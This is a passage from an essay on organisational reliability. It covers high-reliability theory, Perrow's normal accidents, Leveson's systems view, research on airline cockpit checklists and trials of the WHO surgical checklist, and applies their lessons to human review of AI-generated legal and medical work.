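The fifth habit is deference to expertise, Weick and Sutcliffe's later name for what was originally called *underspecification of structures*. Decisions go to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. A paralegal who has read the cited opinion could hold up a brief that a partner wants to sign. This is hard to do when the partner decides who gets promoted, even if the firm's policy allows it.

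Even a well-trained crew can lose the habit quickly. In February 2001, the American submarine USS *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese training ship and killed nine people. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2003) notes that the sonar operator and another crewman did not question their captain's actions, though their jobs required it. It describes a high-reliability organisation becoming a low-reliability one within hours. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a handout from Finland's transport agency, Traficom, says that preoccupation with failure is also hard to keep up.

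### The exchange of 1994

Sagan's 1993 comparison of the two theories mostly favoured Perrow, and La Porte and Rochlin argued with Perrow about it in print the following year. *Learning Processes for crisis management* (2021) describes optimists who thought organisations could make complex systems safe with backup staff and equipment, constant training, a willingness to learn and managers who put safety first. The pessimists thought this was an illusion.

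Perrow's side charged that high-reliability theorists had picked out successes. If researchers study only organisations with good records, they will find training and open discussion, but they can't tell whether these produced the record. Other organisations may have trained just as hard and had an accident anyway. The pessimists have the same problem in reverse, because they start from disasters. To settle the question, researchers would have to choose organisations before knowing their records, score their habits and then count accidents.

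La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had never promised zero accidents. They were trying to explain how some organisations perform so well at tasks that should go wrong more often. Their early writing supports this claim. The 1987 paper called Perrow's idea of normal accidents well grounded in experience and theory, and included an estimate of how often serious errors escape.

The reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test. If the theory allows for some accidents, a single crash can't refute it. The *Greeneville* shows the extreme form of this problem. If a crew counts as highly reliable until it has an accident, the label can never be wrong. Roberts later conceded another part of the charge, writing in *Organizing for Reliability* that the group had studied parts of larger organisations, which might not represent the whole. Flight operations, for example, are only part of a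 carrier's work, which also includes navigation, supply and housing six thousand people. A law firm might likewise have an excellent appeals group and a careless contracts group.

Any firm that uses the theory to reassure clients is also claiming more than the theory's founders did. They said only that disciplined organisations can make serious failures very rare. A firm would need its own numbers to show that it has done so.

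### Leveson's third position

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer mentioned earlier, thinks both camps misunderstood the systems they were arguing about. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, her 2009 paper with Nicolas Dulac, Karen Marais and John Carroll, argues that a system's risk depends on its specific design and its technical and social uncertainties, so nobody can infer it from the industry the system belongs to. The paper counts an organisation's culture among the things that control how people in the system behave.

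They point out that several industries Perrow placed in the dangerous corner of his chart have good safety records, while mining, which he rated as less complex, has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some systems simple because they had few accidents, which would make part of his argument circular.

Their main objection is that the optimists studied organisations that were much less tightly coupled than they claimed. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately reduced the coupling, dividing the sky into sectors and leaving enough space between planes for a controller to notice a mistake and fix it. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay a landing or send a plane elsewhere. Rochlin and colleagues had already said that controllers stay well away from danger, so the disagreement is about carriers, which they described as operating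 under the most extreme conditions.

Leveson and colleagues also separate reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification says, and a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable losses. The Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 although every part worked as specified. When its legs unfolded, they produced a brief signal that engineers knew about and considered normal. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines. Checking each part more carefully would not have helped, because the fault was in how two correct parts worked together.

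Similarly, every citation in a brief may be accurate while the brief concedes a point the client needed, as in the AI-written briefs Hicks described. A team that checks forty citations one by one can catch every citation error and still file a brief that loses the appeal.

They also explain why the young sailor's authority works so well. He can only stop a landing, and on a carrier in open water stopping is nearly always safe. At a busy airport it may not be, because pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to planes taking off on a crossing runway. By this reasoning, a law firm can safely let any reviewer hold back a brief if the deadline is a day away, but a hospital can't give everyone the same power over urgent drugs, because holding back a dose can also kill a patient.

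Leveson and colleagues instead want designers to work down from the losses they must prevent, asking which conditions must always hold, who or what enforces each one, and how anyone would find out if it failed. They rank extra checkers low because redundancy is costly and doesn't fix design flaws. They would rather remove the hazard or make the mistake impossible, as with plugs that fit only the right socket. A court's filing system could similarly refuse any citation that matched no real case. Nobody would have to stay alert for fakes, though misstatements would still get through.

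The third position has less evidence than its confident tone suggests. Leveson and colleagues list several uses of their method, including in the space shuttle programme and outpatient surgery at a Boston hospital. Those projects show that people can carry out the analysis, but the paper doesn't report that accidents fell afterwards. The best safety record in the paper comes from the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which was not one of their projects. SUBSAFE covers only flooding and recovery from it, and in 45 years it had not lost a submarine to a failure of hull integrity. Leveson and colleagues attribute much of this to the programme's narrow goal, which rarely conflicts with the rest of the mission. A law firm could set itself a goal that narrow, such as never citing a case that doesn't exist, and have a realistic chance of meeting it.

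### Who has the carriers' advantages

Leveson and colleagues doubt that most organisations could copy the carriers, because most lack the conditions the carriers had. La Porte wrote that people in high-reliability organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Their equipment also changed slowly. The table lists four conditions that helped these organisations and compares them with conditions in three kinds of organisation that now check AI output. The entries are rough, and a large teaching hospital will differ from a small one.

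| Condition | Carrier in peacetime | Law firm | Hospital | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable technology | Few major changes in 75 years | Stable courts, fast-changing AI tools | Familiar treatments, new AI tools | Changes with each model |
| Quick feedback | Seconds | Months, or never | Minutes for some drug errors, years for a missed tumour | Minutes for code that fails a test, unknown for subtle faults |
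| Money for slack | Yes, units run below capacity | Only if partners give up hours that AI saves | Little on a busy ward | Money, but little time |
| Outside watchers | Exercise referees, other ships | Opponents and judges, who read some of the cases | Regulators and insurers | Some, mostly with the company's consent |

The law firm's biggest problem is probably a lack of feedback. A deck crew that sets an engine wrongly finds out at once, and it makes up to a thousand settings on a busy day. A lawyer who approves a misstated case may never hear about it, so years of reviewing may not necessarily make her better at catching such errors.

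Hospitals face more outside oversight than law firms and have worked on safety for decades. Even so, David Bates told the National Academies workshop that a recent study had found harm in one in four hospital patients. Leveson and colleagues argue that medicine can't simply put safety first, because doctors have to weigh the risk of a treatment against the risk of going without it.

Commercial pressure affects all three. A carrier on exercise can cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. NASA's goals were harder to reconcile. Before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, its managers gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for finishing the space station. Leveson and colleagues later simulated NASA's plans to return to the Moon and found that rushing development made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than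 2%, because hurried work had to be redone. The simulation covered only one agency, but a firm that cuts review time to meet its deadlines should still want to know how much of the saved time goes into corrections.

### Applying the theory to AI

Dietterich, a computer scientist, argues that in high-risk uses the people and the AI system together have to work as a high-reliability organisation. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried the automated Aegis defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board. The US Navy then brought high-reliability practices to its Aegis ships, according to Paul Scharre, whose account Dietterich cites as a precedent.

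Dietterich's most useful proposal is that organisations should not deploy AI where the people around it can't achieve high reliability. He compares two uses of face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events, where it correctly picked out 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. Dietterich thinks a police force could manage that if officers checked every alarm carefully. The same software could run on an officer's body camera, but an officer facing someone who may be armed can't check anything carefully.

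By that test, a law firm could qualify if it had a day to read each draft, but not if it had only forty minutes. But Dietterich doesn't say how an organisation would prove that it qualifies, and a firm that wants to use the tool has an incentive to decide that it does.

He also suggests that AI systems monitor their human colleagues for overconfidence or fading attention, and stop the work when they detect either. That might help a tired reviewer, but people would have one more automated system to trust, and could relax because it hadn't stopped them. They may also behave differently when a machine monitors them. At the National Academies workshop, Tara Behrend described surgical students who performed unnaturally while training with an AI system because they were afraid it would record their mistakes.

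Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, holds AI safety researchers to similar standards. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie does not think anyone can set such a figure for AI, because nobody has the accident statistics and the systems keep changing. He asks instead that the evidence for a safety claim be stronger when the possible harm is worse, and that outsiders check it. In a pilot study of ten AI alignment papers, he found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. The sample is tiny and he coded it alone, but he calculates that the true share of papers citing such a check is unlikely to be above about 28%.

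At the workshop, Bates said he expects people to oversee AI less closely as it becomes more accurate, a worry that applies even to a team with every advantage in the table. On an aircraft carrier, each landing reminds the crew of the danger, however good their safety record is. A reviewer whose last three hundred drafts were clean has no similar reminder to stay alert.

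## Do checks keep working once they are routine? The airline checklist

Airline pilots are a good test of whether experts keep checking carefully once a check becomes routine. They are carefully trained, run the same checklists on every flight, and are on board if something goes wrong, so few lawyers or programmers have as much at stake in their work. If pilots still become careless about checks, strong incentives alone won't keep lawyers checking carefully.

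### Where the checklist came from

On 30 October 1935, Boeing's Model 299, the favourite to become the US Army's new bomber, took off from Wright Field in Ohio, pitched up, stalled at about 300 feet and crashed. Two of the five men on board died. The lock that stopped the plane's tail surfaces from flapping in high winds on the ground was still on. According to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935), the investigators thought a pilot probably wouldn't discover the lock until it was too late, because the run along the ground would have felt nearly normal.

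According to the Air Force's Air Combat Command, the pilot, the co-pilot and a third pilot standing between them all forgot the lock. The co-pilot later recalled that "for some reason we were in a hurry". The investigators were less certain that anyone forgot, and said the pilot might have pressed the release handle only partway or the mechanism might have failed.

Some critics thought the bomber was too big for anyone to handle. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013), the Army decided that the real limit was human memory and wrote checklists for takeoff, flight and landing. More than 12,000 of the bombers were later built as the B-17. Airmen had used similar lists before, but only sporadically. Army rules from 1911 required a pilot and a mechanic to inspect the plane independently before every flight.

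On a modern airliner, the pilots usually set the controls from memory first, in a fixed order called a flow. Then they run a checklist that covers the most important items. The monitoring pilot, who isn't flying, reads out an item such as "landing gear". The flying pilot looks at it and gives a standard reply, "down, three green", meaning three green lights show that the wheels are locked in place. The monitoring pilot then looks as well. This method is called challenge and response. Each important item should therefore get three looks, one during the flow and two during the checklist.

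### A loose check that crews and airlines tighten

In *Human factors of flight-deck checklists*, a study for NASA, Degani and Wiener (1991) examined how crews use checklists in practice, a subject researchers had largely ignored. They watched crews at work and searched accident and incident reports. They described the ways checklists fail but didn't measure how often each failure happens.

They used Perrow's theory to explain what they saw. A checklist is in principle linear and loosely coupled, because most items stand alone and the crew can pause between them, but in practice crews and airlines tie it to other work. One captain repeatedly put off starting an engine to save fuel, even when he had plenty of fuel and almost no queue ahead of him. He then had to start it while steering and looking out for landing traffic, and he monitored the engine poorly. Some airlines placed critical items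 at the end of the taxi checklist, so crews reached them just as they were about to enter the runway.

The flaps are one such item. They extend from the wings to give extra lift at low speed, and an airliner that takes off without extending them may not be able to climb. In August 1987, a Northwest Airlines crew took off from Detroit with the flaps retracted, and the crash killed 156 people. The runway had changed, and investigators speculated that the first officer had put off setting the flaps until he knew which runway they would use. The warning system that should have alerted the crew had also failed.

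A Delta crew made the same mistake in Dallas a year later, and 14 people died. Delta's taxi checklist listed the flaps after the steps for a delayed engine start. The crew began to start the engine when they thought they were fourth in line for takeoff. Within 15 seconds, the tower cleared them onto the runway, and they hurried through the rest of the list.

Degani and Wiener recommended finishing the taxi checklist close to the gate and putting the most critical items first, since an interruption becomes more likely as the list goes on. They also suggested checking one or two vital settings twice, but warned against repeating many items because crews may then take the whole list less seriously. The same warning would be reasonable for a law firm considering a new sign-off after every embarrassing error. They also pointed out that nobody can force a captain to use a checklist if he chooses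 not to.

Many airlines redesigned their checklists after this work, but that didn't end the problem. In August 2008, a Spanair crew took off from Madrid without flaps, in the same type of aircraft as the one in Detroit, and 154 people died.

### Sixty ordinary flights

In *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) collected evidence for NASA on how often checks fail on flights that land safely, which accidents can't show. Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 normal flights from the spare cockpit seat between 2005 and 2008. The flights covered three airlines, one of which accounted for only two flights.

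Before each flight, Berman studied the airline's manual. He then noted every deviation from it that he could see, however small. He and Dismukes used the word "deviations" and mostly avoided "errors" because some deviations were sensible. For example, a pilot who answers air traffic control before making a required call has deviated from the manual but may have done the right thing.

They sorted the deviations into three groups. Checklist deviations include skipping an item or answering without looking. Monitoring deviations include leaving out a required call and losing track of what the aircraft is doing. Primary-procedure deviations occur in operating the aircraft, such as when setting its systems, programming the autopilot or talking to controllers. A deviation counted as caught if somebody noticed and corrected it.

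| Kind of deviation | Number | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist use | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 22 | 6% |
| Primary procedures | 314 | 111 | 35% |
| All | 899 | 161 | 18% |

That comes to an average of 15 deviations per flight, with a range from 1 to 38. The 18% slightly overstates how well the pilots did, because the two of them caught only 129 of the deviations, or 14%. Air traffic controllers caught 17, and flight attendants and aircraft systems caught four. Berman caught the other 11, since anyone in that seat has to speak up about a serious safety problem.

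These figures are far below the 90% catch rate in the earlier example of legal briefs, but the two aren't directly comparable. Many of the deviations needed no correction, and a pilot may have noticed one and let it pass. The closest match to a wrong citation is a wrongly set system, such as windshield heat that nobody turned on. Berman saw 62 of those, and somebody caught 32 (52%), which is still well below 90% even though the pilots were experts whose lives depended on the aircraft.

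Dismukes and Berman cite higher rates from other researchers. Crews caught 36% of errors in an earlier set of cockpit observations and 63% in a simulator study. They think their own figure is lower partly because they recorded trivial deviations and partly because a simulator can't reproduce all the pressures of a real flight. The true rate for serious errors could therefore be well above 18%. Also, nobody can test how consistently Berman spotted deviations, because only one observer could go on each flight.

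Catch rates varied widely by type of error. Crews and controllers caught 14 of 18 mistakes on the autopilot's control panel and 25 of 33 slips in dealing with air traffic control, but only one of the 113 cases in which a pilot skipped a required verification. A mistake in the autopilot settings can soon turn the plane the wrong way, while a skipped verification usually has no visible effect. Likewise, a law partner reading a brief can spot a garbled sentence more easily than a cited case that her associate never opened.

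The study also gives optimists some support, because the pilots did nearly everything right. At one airline, the checklists for a single flight contained 197 challenges and responses, so the average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight works out to about 1.6 for every 100. Each item can go wrong in several ways, so Dismukes and Berman put the rate per opportunity at well under 1%. The pilots still deviated 15 times a flight in total because each flight gave them so many chances.

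### Did routine make the pilots careless?

Pilots in their first year in a job and aircraft type deviated about as often as everyone else. If routine wore down everyone's attention, the more experienced pilots should have deviated more. But both of the main airlines hired only experienced pilots, so even the newcomers had years of habit behind them. The study also compared different pilots at one time rather than following the same pilots for years, so it can't rule out a slow decline.

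Experience working together seems to help. Crews on their first day together averaged 18.6 deviations a flight, while other crews averaged 13.9. Late flights had no more deviations than on-time flights, which is some evidence that hurry doesn't explain all the deviations.

Crews also differed a lot. Berman saw at most two checklist deviations on each of 31 flights, and between three and thirteen on each of the other 29. Crews who deviated more before takeoff also tended to deviate more afterwards (correlation 0.54), so some of the difference probably comes from the crews' habits. That supports the high-reliability theorists, because it means some crews can run the same list for years and still do it properly. But passengers can't choose a careful crew, just as clients usually can't tell which lawyers read every case.

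Rank affected who got corrected. When captains were monitoring, they caught 28% of the flying pilot's deviations, but first officers caught only 12%. Berman couldn't tell whether the first officers noticed fewer deviations or kept quiet about them. In earlier simulator research, pilots of both ranks most often said they had kept quiet because the mistake seemed minor. A first officer who objects to every small slip risks creating tension in the cockpit, but can't always tell in advance which slips will matter.

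### How a practised check fails

Dismukes and Berman draw on research into memory and attention to explain the deviations. They didn't interview the crews, and they call their explanations somewhat speculative, but the reasoning is easy to follow.

When a pilot hears a challenge about a switch he set during the flow a minute earlier, he may give the standard reply from memory instead of looking at the switch. His memory is usually right, but he has set the same switch on hundreds of flights, perhaps one of them only a few hours ago, and he can confuse one flight with another. Berman recorded 43 cases of pilots replying without looking properly, and 17 of pilots running a whole checklist from memory. Reading each line feels slow and clumsy to someone who knows the list by heart. A lawyer who often cites the same precedent could similarly remember checking it when she had checked it for a different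 brief.

Looking at the switch doesn't always help, because people tend to see what they expect. The landing-gear lights are green almost every time, so a pilot who glances at them may see green even when they aren't. According to Dismukes and Berman, a look shorter than about three-tenths of a second is too brief to take in the information. Each correct reading strengthens the expectation, so a more reliable system is harder to check. Someone reviewing an AI tool that gets 98% of its citations right would face the same problem.

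Three such checks failed before the crash of a Helios Airways flight from Cyprus on 14 August 2005. Someone, apparently a maintenance worker, had left the cabin pressure control on manual. The pilots should have switched it back to automatic while preparing the aircraft, but they missed it then, on the checklist before starting the engines, and again on the checklist after takeoff. As the cabin lost pressure, a warning sounded, but they apparently mistook it for one about takeoff settings. They kept climbing until they passed out from lack of oxygen. The autopilot held the plane at about 34,000 feet until the engines stopped, and all 121 people on board died.

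Three independent checks that each catch 90% of errors would let only one error in a thousand through. But if the same two pilots do all three checks and the same expectation misleads them each time, close to one in ten could get through. Repeating a check is therefore a poor substitute for adding a different kind of check.

A vague checklist item makes it easier to miss part of what needs checking. On one airline's checklist, the reply to "Pressurization" was "Checked", which was supposed to cover four switches and two gauges. Dismukes and Berman would rather have the pilot read out the setting or the number on the gauge. A law firm could do the same by having reviewers copy out the sentence in each opinion that supports the claim. Reviewers can write "checked" without opening the case, but they would have trouble copying out a supporting sentence if the opinion didn't contain one.

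Interruptions cause a different kind of failure. When a crew can't complete an item yet, they have to remember to come back to it, and a paper list doesn't remind them. Degani and Wiener quote a crew who reached the fuel item in Denver before the plane had been fuelled. They put the item off, finished the list and took off. About ten minutes later, they noticed they hadn't been fuelled and flew back. By the crew's account, the fuel arrived after the end of the checklist on roughly three-quarters of that airline's Denver departures, so putting the item off had become normal.

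Pilots also run checklists while doing something else. People mostly handle two tasks by switching between them, and can lose track of one while attending to the other. Degani and Wiener cite a captain who ran through a checklist with his co-pilot while taxiing and mistook an active runway for a taxiway. He braked just short of it, and another plane sped past right in front of him. The safety check itself nearly caused an accident, much as some of the safeguards Sagan describes did.

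Crews can also come to depend on an alarm. As a plane nears its assigned altitude, the monitoring pilot must call out "1,000 feet to go" just before an automatic chime sounds. Pilots missed that call about a third of the time, often because they spoke only after the chime. The call is supposed to protect against a wrongly set autopilot, but the chime may never sound if the autopilot is set wrongly, so a pilot who waits for it no longer provides an independent check. Similarly, a lawyer who rereads only the citations that a tool has flagged is likely to miss errors in the others.

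Pilots feel the bounce of a bad landing, but they rarely notice when they skip a verification, because the switch was usually in the right place anyway. Dismukes and Berman suggest creating the missing feedback in training. An instructor would quietly ask one pilot to make a deliberate mistake, and the other would learn at once whether he had caught it.

### Why airliners rarely crash

Airlines worldwide make roughly 40 million flights a year, and in most recent years fewer than ten of them, or less than one in four million, have ended in a fatal accident. Yet on Berman's 60 flights, crews left 30 wrong settings uncorrected, or one for every two flights. If every airline were like these three, crews would leave about 20 million wrong settings uncorrected each year. This extrapolation is crude, and many of the settings hardly matter, but nearly all errors that crews miss clearly do no lasting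 harm.

Dismukes and Berman examined the effects of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights. About 89% had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. Another 12 led to further errors, and 44 put the aircraft into a state that the crew had to correct, such as the wrong speed or too little reserve fuel. There were about 1.4 deviations of this last kind per flight, and every flight landed safely.

If a pilot misses a check, several layers of protection that don't depend on that pilot can still prevent a crash. If the monitoring pilot forgets the altitude call, the autopilot will normally level the plane anyway. If someone has programmed the autopilot wrongly, a controller may notice on radar. If the controller doesn't, a collision-warning system can alert the pilots to another aircraft nearby.

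Crews also have time and space to recover. On 11 of the 60 flights, the plane came in to land with its speed, height or settings outside the airline's limits. One crew broke off the landing, as the rules require, and two corrected the problem in time. The other eight continued past the point where they should have broken it off. All eight got the plane under control before touchdown, though one did so only 200 feet above the ground and landed too far along the runway. A crew that lands safely this way on long runways may misjudge the risk on a short one.

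So the accident rate reflects the whole system and is weak evidence of how well crews run their checklists. Good engineering can both make up for sloppy checks and hide them. When other layers of protection save a careless crew, the crew doesn't experience the bad result that would have taught it to be more careful. Dismukes and Berman warn that aviation's safety record makes it hard to notice when safety starts to decline.

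Accident statistics can also mislead in the other direction, by appearing to prove that monitoring lapses cause crashes. American investigators found poor monitoring or a failure to speak up in 84% of the major airline accidents they blamed on crews over 12 years. But Berman saw at least one monitoring deviation on each of his 60 safe flights. His definition was broader, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a lapse that occurs on nearly every flight can't by itself explain why a few crash.

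Accidents seem to happen when several things fail at once, as at Three Mile Island. In the Detroit crash, the crew misused the checklist and coordinated poorly, and the warning system was not working. Degani and Wiener thought that any one of these problems alone would probably not have caused an accident. A review of airline accidents by Dismukes, Berman and a colleague found that most involved several problems together. Crews often stopped monitoring as their workload grew. Multiplying the miss rates of the separate layers of checking therefore makes a system look safer than it is, because people are likely to miss more errors just when the other layers are failing.

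### Which layers AI-written work has

A firm that uses AI can gain as much from a new layer of checks as from a much better reviewer, but only if the new layer catches errors that reviewers miss.

Software developers have the most layers of checks. They can run automatic tests, release a change to a few users first, and restore the old version if something breaks. Automatic tests are a bit like the takeoff warning, because they still run when people are bored or assume the code is fine. But they only cover what somebody thought to test, and they add less if the same AI system wrote both the code and the tests from the same misunderstanding.

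A hospital has some of these layers for drugs. A pharmacist may question a strange dose in an AI-drafted discharge summary before the patient takes the drug. But if the draft leaves out a diagnosis, the pharmacist sees nothing to question, and the patient's own doctor may not learn of the diagnosis for months.

A legal brief has fewer layers of checking after the firm's own review. The main one is an opponent or judge who reads the cited opinions. Like air traffic controllers, they watch from outside, but a controller who spots a wrong altitude helps the crew fix it before anyone gets hurt, while an opponent who spots a false quotation tells the judge. This keeps the court from relying on the error, but by then the lawyer may face a sanction and the client may have lost the court's trust.

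## Does a check work when everyone is ordered to use it? The surgical safety checklist

Airline crews have used checklists for so long that researchers can't easily tell how many crashes the lists prevent. Surgery offers better evidence because thousands of hospitals adopted much the same checklist after 2008, some by choice and some on government orders, and researchers compared deaths before and after. Their results matter for rules like the Denver court's, which order everyone to check and certify that they did.

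### Three pauses in an operation

The World Health Organization (WHO) issued guidelines on safe surgery in 2008, and a team of doctors and researchers condensed them into a list of 19 items. Staff confirm the items aloud at three points in every operation.

| Pause | Who takes part | What they confirm | Errors they hope to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in, before the anaesthetic | At least the nurse and the anaesthetist | Identity, consent, marked site, allergies, breathing risks, a working oxygen monitor, fluids if heavy bleeding is likely | Wrong patient or wrong site, a drug the patient can't tolerate, an emergency nobody prepared for |
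| Time out, before the first cut | Everyone in the room | Names and roles, patient and operation again, antibiotics within the past hour, scans on display, expected difficulties | Identity errors that got past the first pause, forgotten antibiotics, a worry that only one person knows about |
| Sign out, before the patient leaves | The nurse, surgeon and anaesthetist | Name of the operation, counts of sponges, needles and instruments, specimen labels, faulty equipment, concerns about recovery | An item left in the patient, a mislabelled specimen, a poor handover |

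Some checklist items verify work just done, such as the sponge count. Others get one person to tell the team what they already know, such as an anaesthetist's concern about this patient.

### The eight-hospital study

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tried the list in hospitals in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

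A before-and-after comparison can't separate the checklist's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. The researchers kept the study under a year to limit this problem. But each hospital also had a local project leader and a full-time data collector, and the researchers told it where its care was weak before it started using the checklist. People also tend to work better when they know they're being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Having a data collector in the operating room didn't account for the improvement, but teams without one may still have known about the study.

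Haynes and colleagues also tracked six safety steps, including timely antibiotics and the sponge count. Teams completed all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 56.7% afterwards. So even with outside help and researchers collecting data, teams missed at least one step for 43% of patients.

The share of patients who got antibiotics correctly rose from 56% to 83%, which probably explains some of the fall in infections. The fall in complications at one hospital, from 11.6% to 7.0%, is harder to explain, because its teams completed all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist. The introductions and briefings may have helped, since nobody could measure how well teams did those, or something unrelated to the checklist may have changed.

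### Ontario's mandate

Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared deaths and complications at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist, covering about 216,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but chance could explain both changes. No hospital had a statistically significant change in deaths. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more.

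These results rule out anything like the halving of deaths in the first study, but not a smaller benefit. The margin of error on the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. If the drop from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, about 64 fewer patients died in the three months after adoption. The study also can't show how many errors the checks caught, because a team can catch a mislabelled specimen without changing the death rate.

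Some Canadian doctors who had helped introduce the checklist wrote in Longwoods, a healthcare publisher, that the study's methods and conclusions troubled them. They had a stake in the checklist's reputation, but they were right that one disappointing result doesn't cancel several good ones.

### Why the results differ

Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with. About 61% of the operations were day surgery, and a fifth were eye operations, so there were few deaths to prevent. Even in the first study, the death rate fell clearly only at the four hospitals in poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%. At the four in richer countries, it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance.

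Low risk can't be the whole explanation, though. Ontario patients who stayed in hospital had a death rate of 1.71% before the checklist, higher than the 1.5% in the first study. After the checklist was introduced, the rate fell only to 1.58%.

The first study may also have overstated the benefit because it had no control group. A Norwegian trial by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, included one. They drew lots to decide the order in which five surgical specialties at two hospitals would start using the checklist. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, the specialties that had not yet started served as the control group.

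After the checklist was introduced, complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 12.4% overall, and to 11.5% where staff completed all three parts. The rate was therefore about 15% where staff completed only part of the checklist or none of it. That is well below the original 19.9%, so either a partial checklist helps or something else improved too. The mix of patients also changed, with orthopaedic operations rising from 33% to 55% of the total. After adjusting for this and other differences, Haugen and colleagues still found that the odds of a complication were about twice as high without the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be chance.

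The trial is fairly good evidence that a checklist can prevent complications in a rich country, so the Ontario result is harder to treat as proof that the list is useless. The trial also raises the question of what Ontario's hospitals did differently.

### Training, and who volunteers for it

Many supporters of the checklist blame the way Ontario introduced it. More than a third of the hospitals started in the same month, April 2010. Nearly all ran some kind of educational programme, but the province didn't require formal team training. *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* contrasts this rapid rollout with a longer effort in South Carolina.

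South Carolina's programme was voluntary. According to a summary in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, it had twelve parts, and each hospital formed a leadership team of clinicians and executives. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) compares the 14 hospitals that completed the programme with 44 others. Between 2010 and 2013, the death rate within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at the hospitals that completed the programme and rose from 3.50% to 3.71% at the others.

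Death rates in the two groups of hospitals had followed similar trends before the programme, which makes the comparison more convincing. But hospitals chose whether to join and whether to finish. Those that finished the twelve-part programme may have had better managers, who would have reduced deaths in other ways too. Atul Gawande, who worked on both this programme and the eight-hospital study, told Medical Xpress (2017) that checklists can save lives but "won't if surgical teams treat them as just ticking a box".

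From January 2007, the US Veterans Health Administration required its surgical hospitals to take part in a team-training programme. Each hospital spent two months preparing, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge one another about risks and to use a checklist to hold briefings before each operation. Trainers then coached each hospital by phone for a year.

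*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) found that deaths fell by 18% at the 74 hospitals that had started the programme and by 7% at 34 that were still waiting to start. Teams described problems they had caught in briefings, such as a patient taking blood thinners. Deaths also fell further the longer a hospital had been in the programme, the opposite of what one would expect if staff were losing interest.

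The trained hospitals started with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and the others with 15, and both groups ended at 14. The trained hospitals may therefore have improved more partly because they started with a higher rate. But when Neily and colleagues compared hospitals with similar starting rates, the drop in the death rate was still about 50% larger with training.

Deaths fell by about 8% in Ontario, close to the 7% fall at the veterans' hospitals without the training. That would be expected if Ontario's order added little to the gradual improvement already happening in surgery. But the two health systems differ in many ways, and Ontario's margin of error also includes an 18% fall.

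Training doesn't always work either. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a systematic review of 25 studies, includes an American project that combined the checklist with team training, monitoring and coaching. The project's death rate went from 0.9% to 1.0%, though infections after bowel surgery fell by half.

A national rollout can also go well. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024), a systematic review, describes a study of all acute hospitals in Scotland that linked the checklist to a 37% relative fall in deaths. Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, so the whole fall can't be attributed to it. Patients who didn't have surgery showed no similar improvement, which suggests that something about surgery had changed. Doctors still generally favour the checklist. *Modifiable Perioperative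 Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery* (2026) associates it with fewer deaths and complications across many kinds of surgery.

Training plausibly helps a mandate work, and the veterans' hospitals are decent evidence that it does. But no study in this group randomly assigned some hospitals to a mandate alone and others to a mandate with training, so the evidence comes from comparing places that also differ in other ways.

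### Recorded checks and real ones

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations from April to June 2010 and in at least 98% in every later period. Researchers who looked more closely at what teams did elsewhere found much lower rates.

| Where | What counted as compliance | Share of operations or patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario, after June 2010 | Hospital reported that staff used the list | 98% or more |
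| Norwegian trial | Nurses recorded that staff did all three parts | 73% |
| Eight-hospital study | Teams completed all six of the tracked safety steps | 57% |
| A Dutch hospital with a mandatory list | Staff completed the list in full | 39% |

Some of the gap comes from differing definitions, because a team can use a list and still miss an item on it. But a record that doesn't distinguish a full check from a partial one is a poor guide to how carefully anyone looked. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* covers an editorial by Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, on the Ontario results, and also casts doubt on the hospitals' figures.

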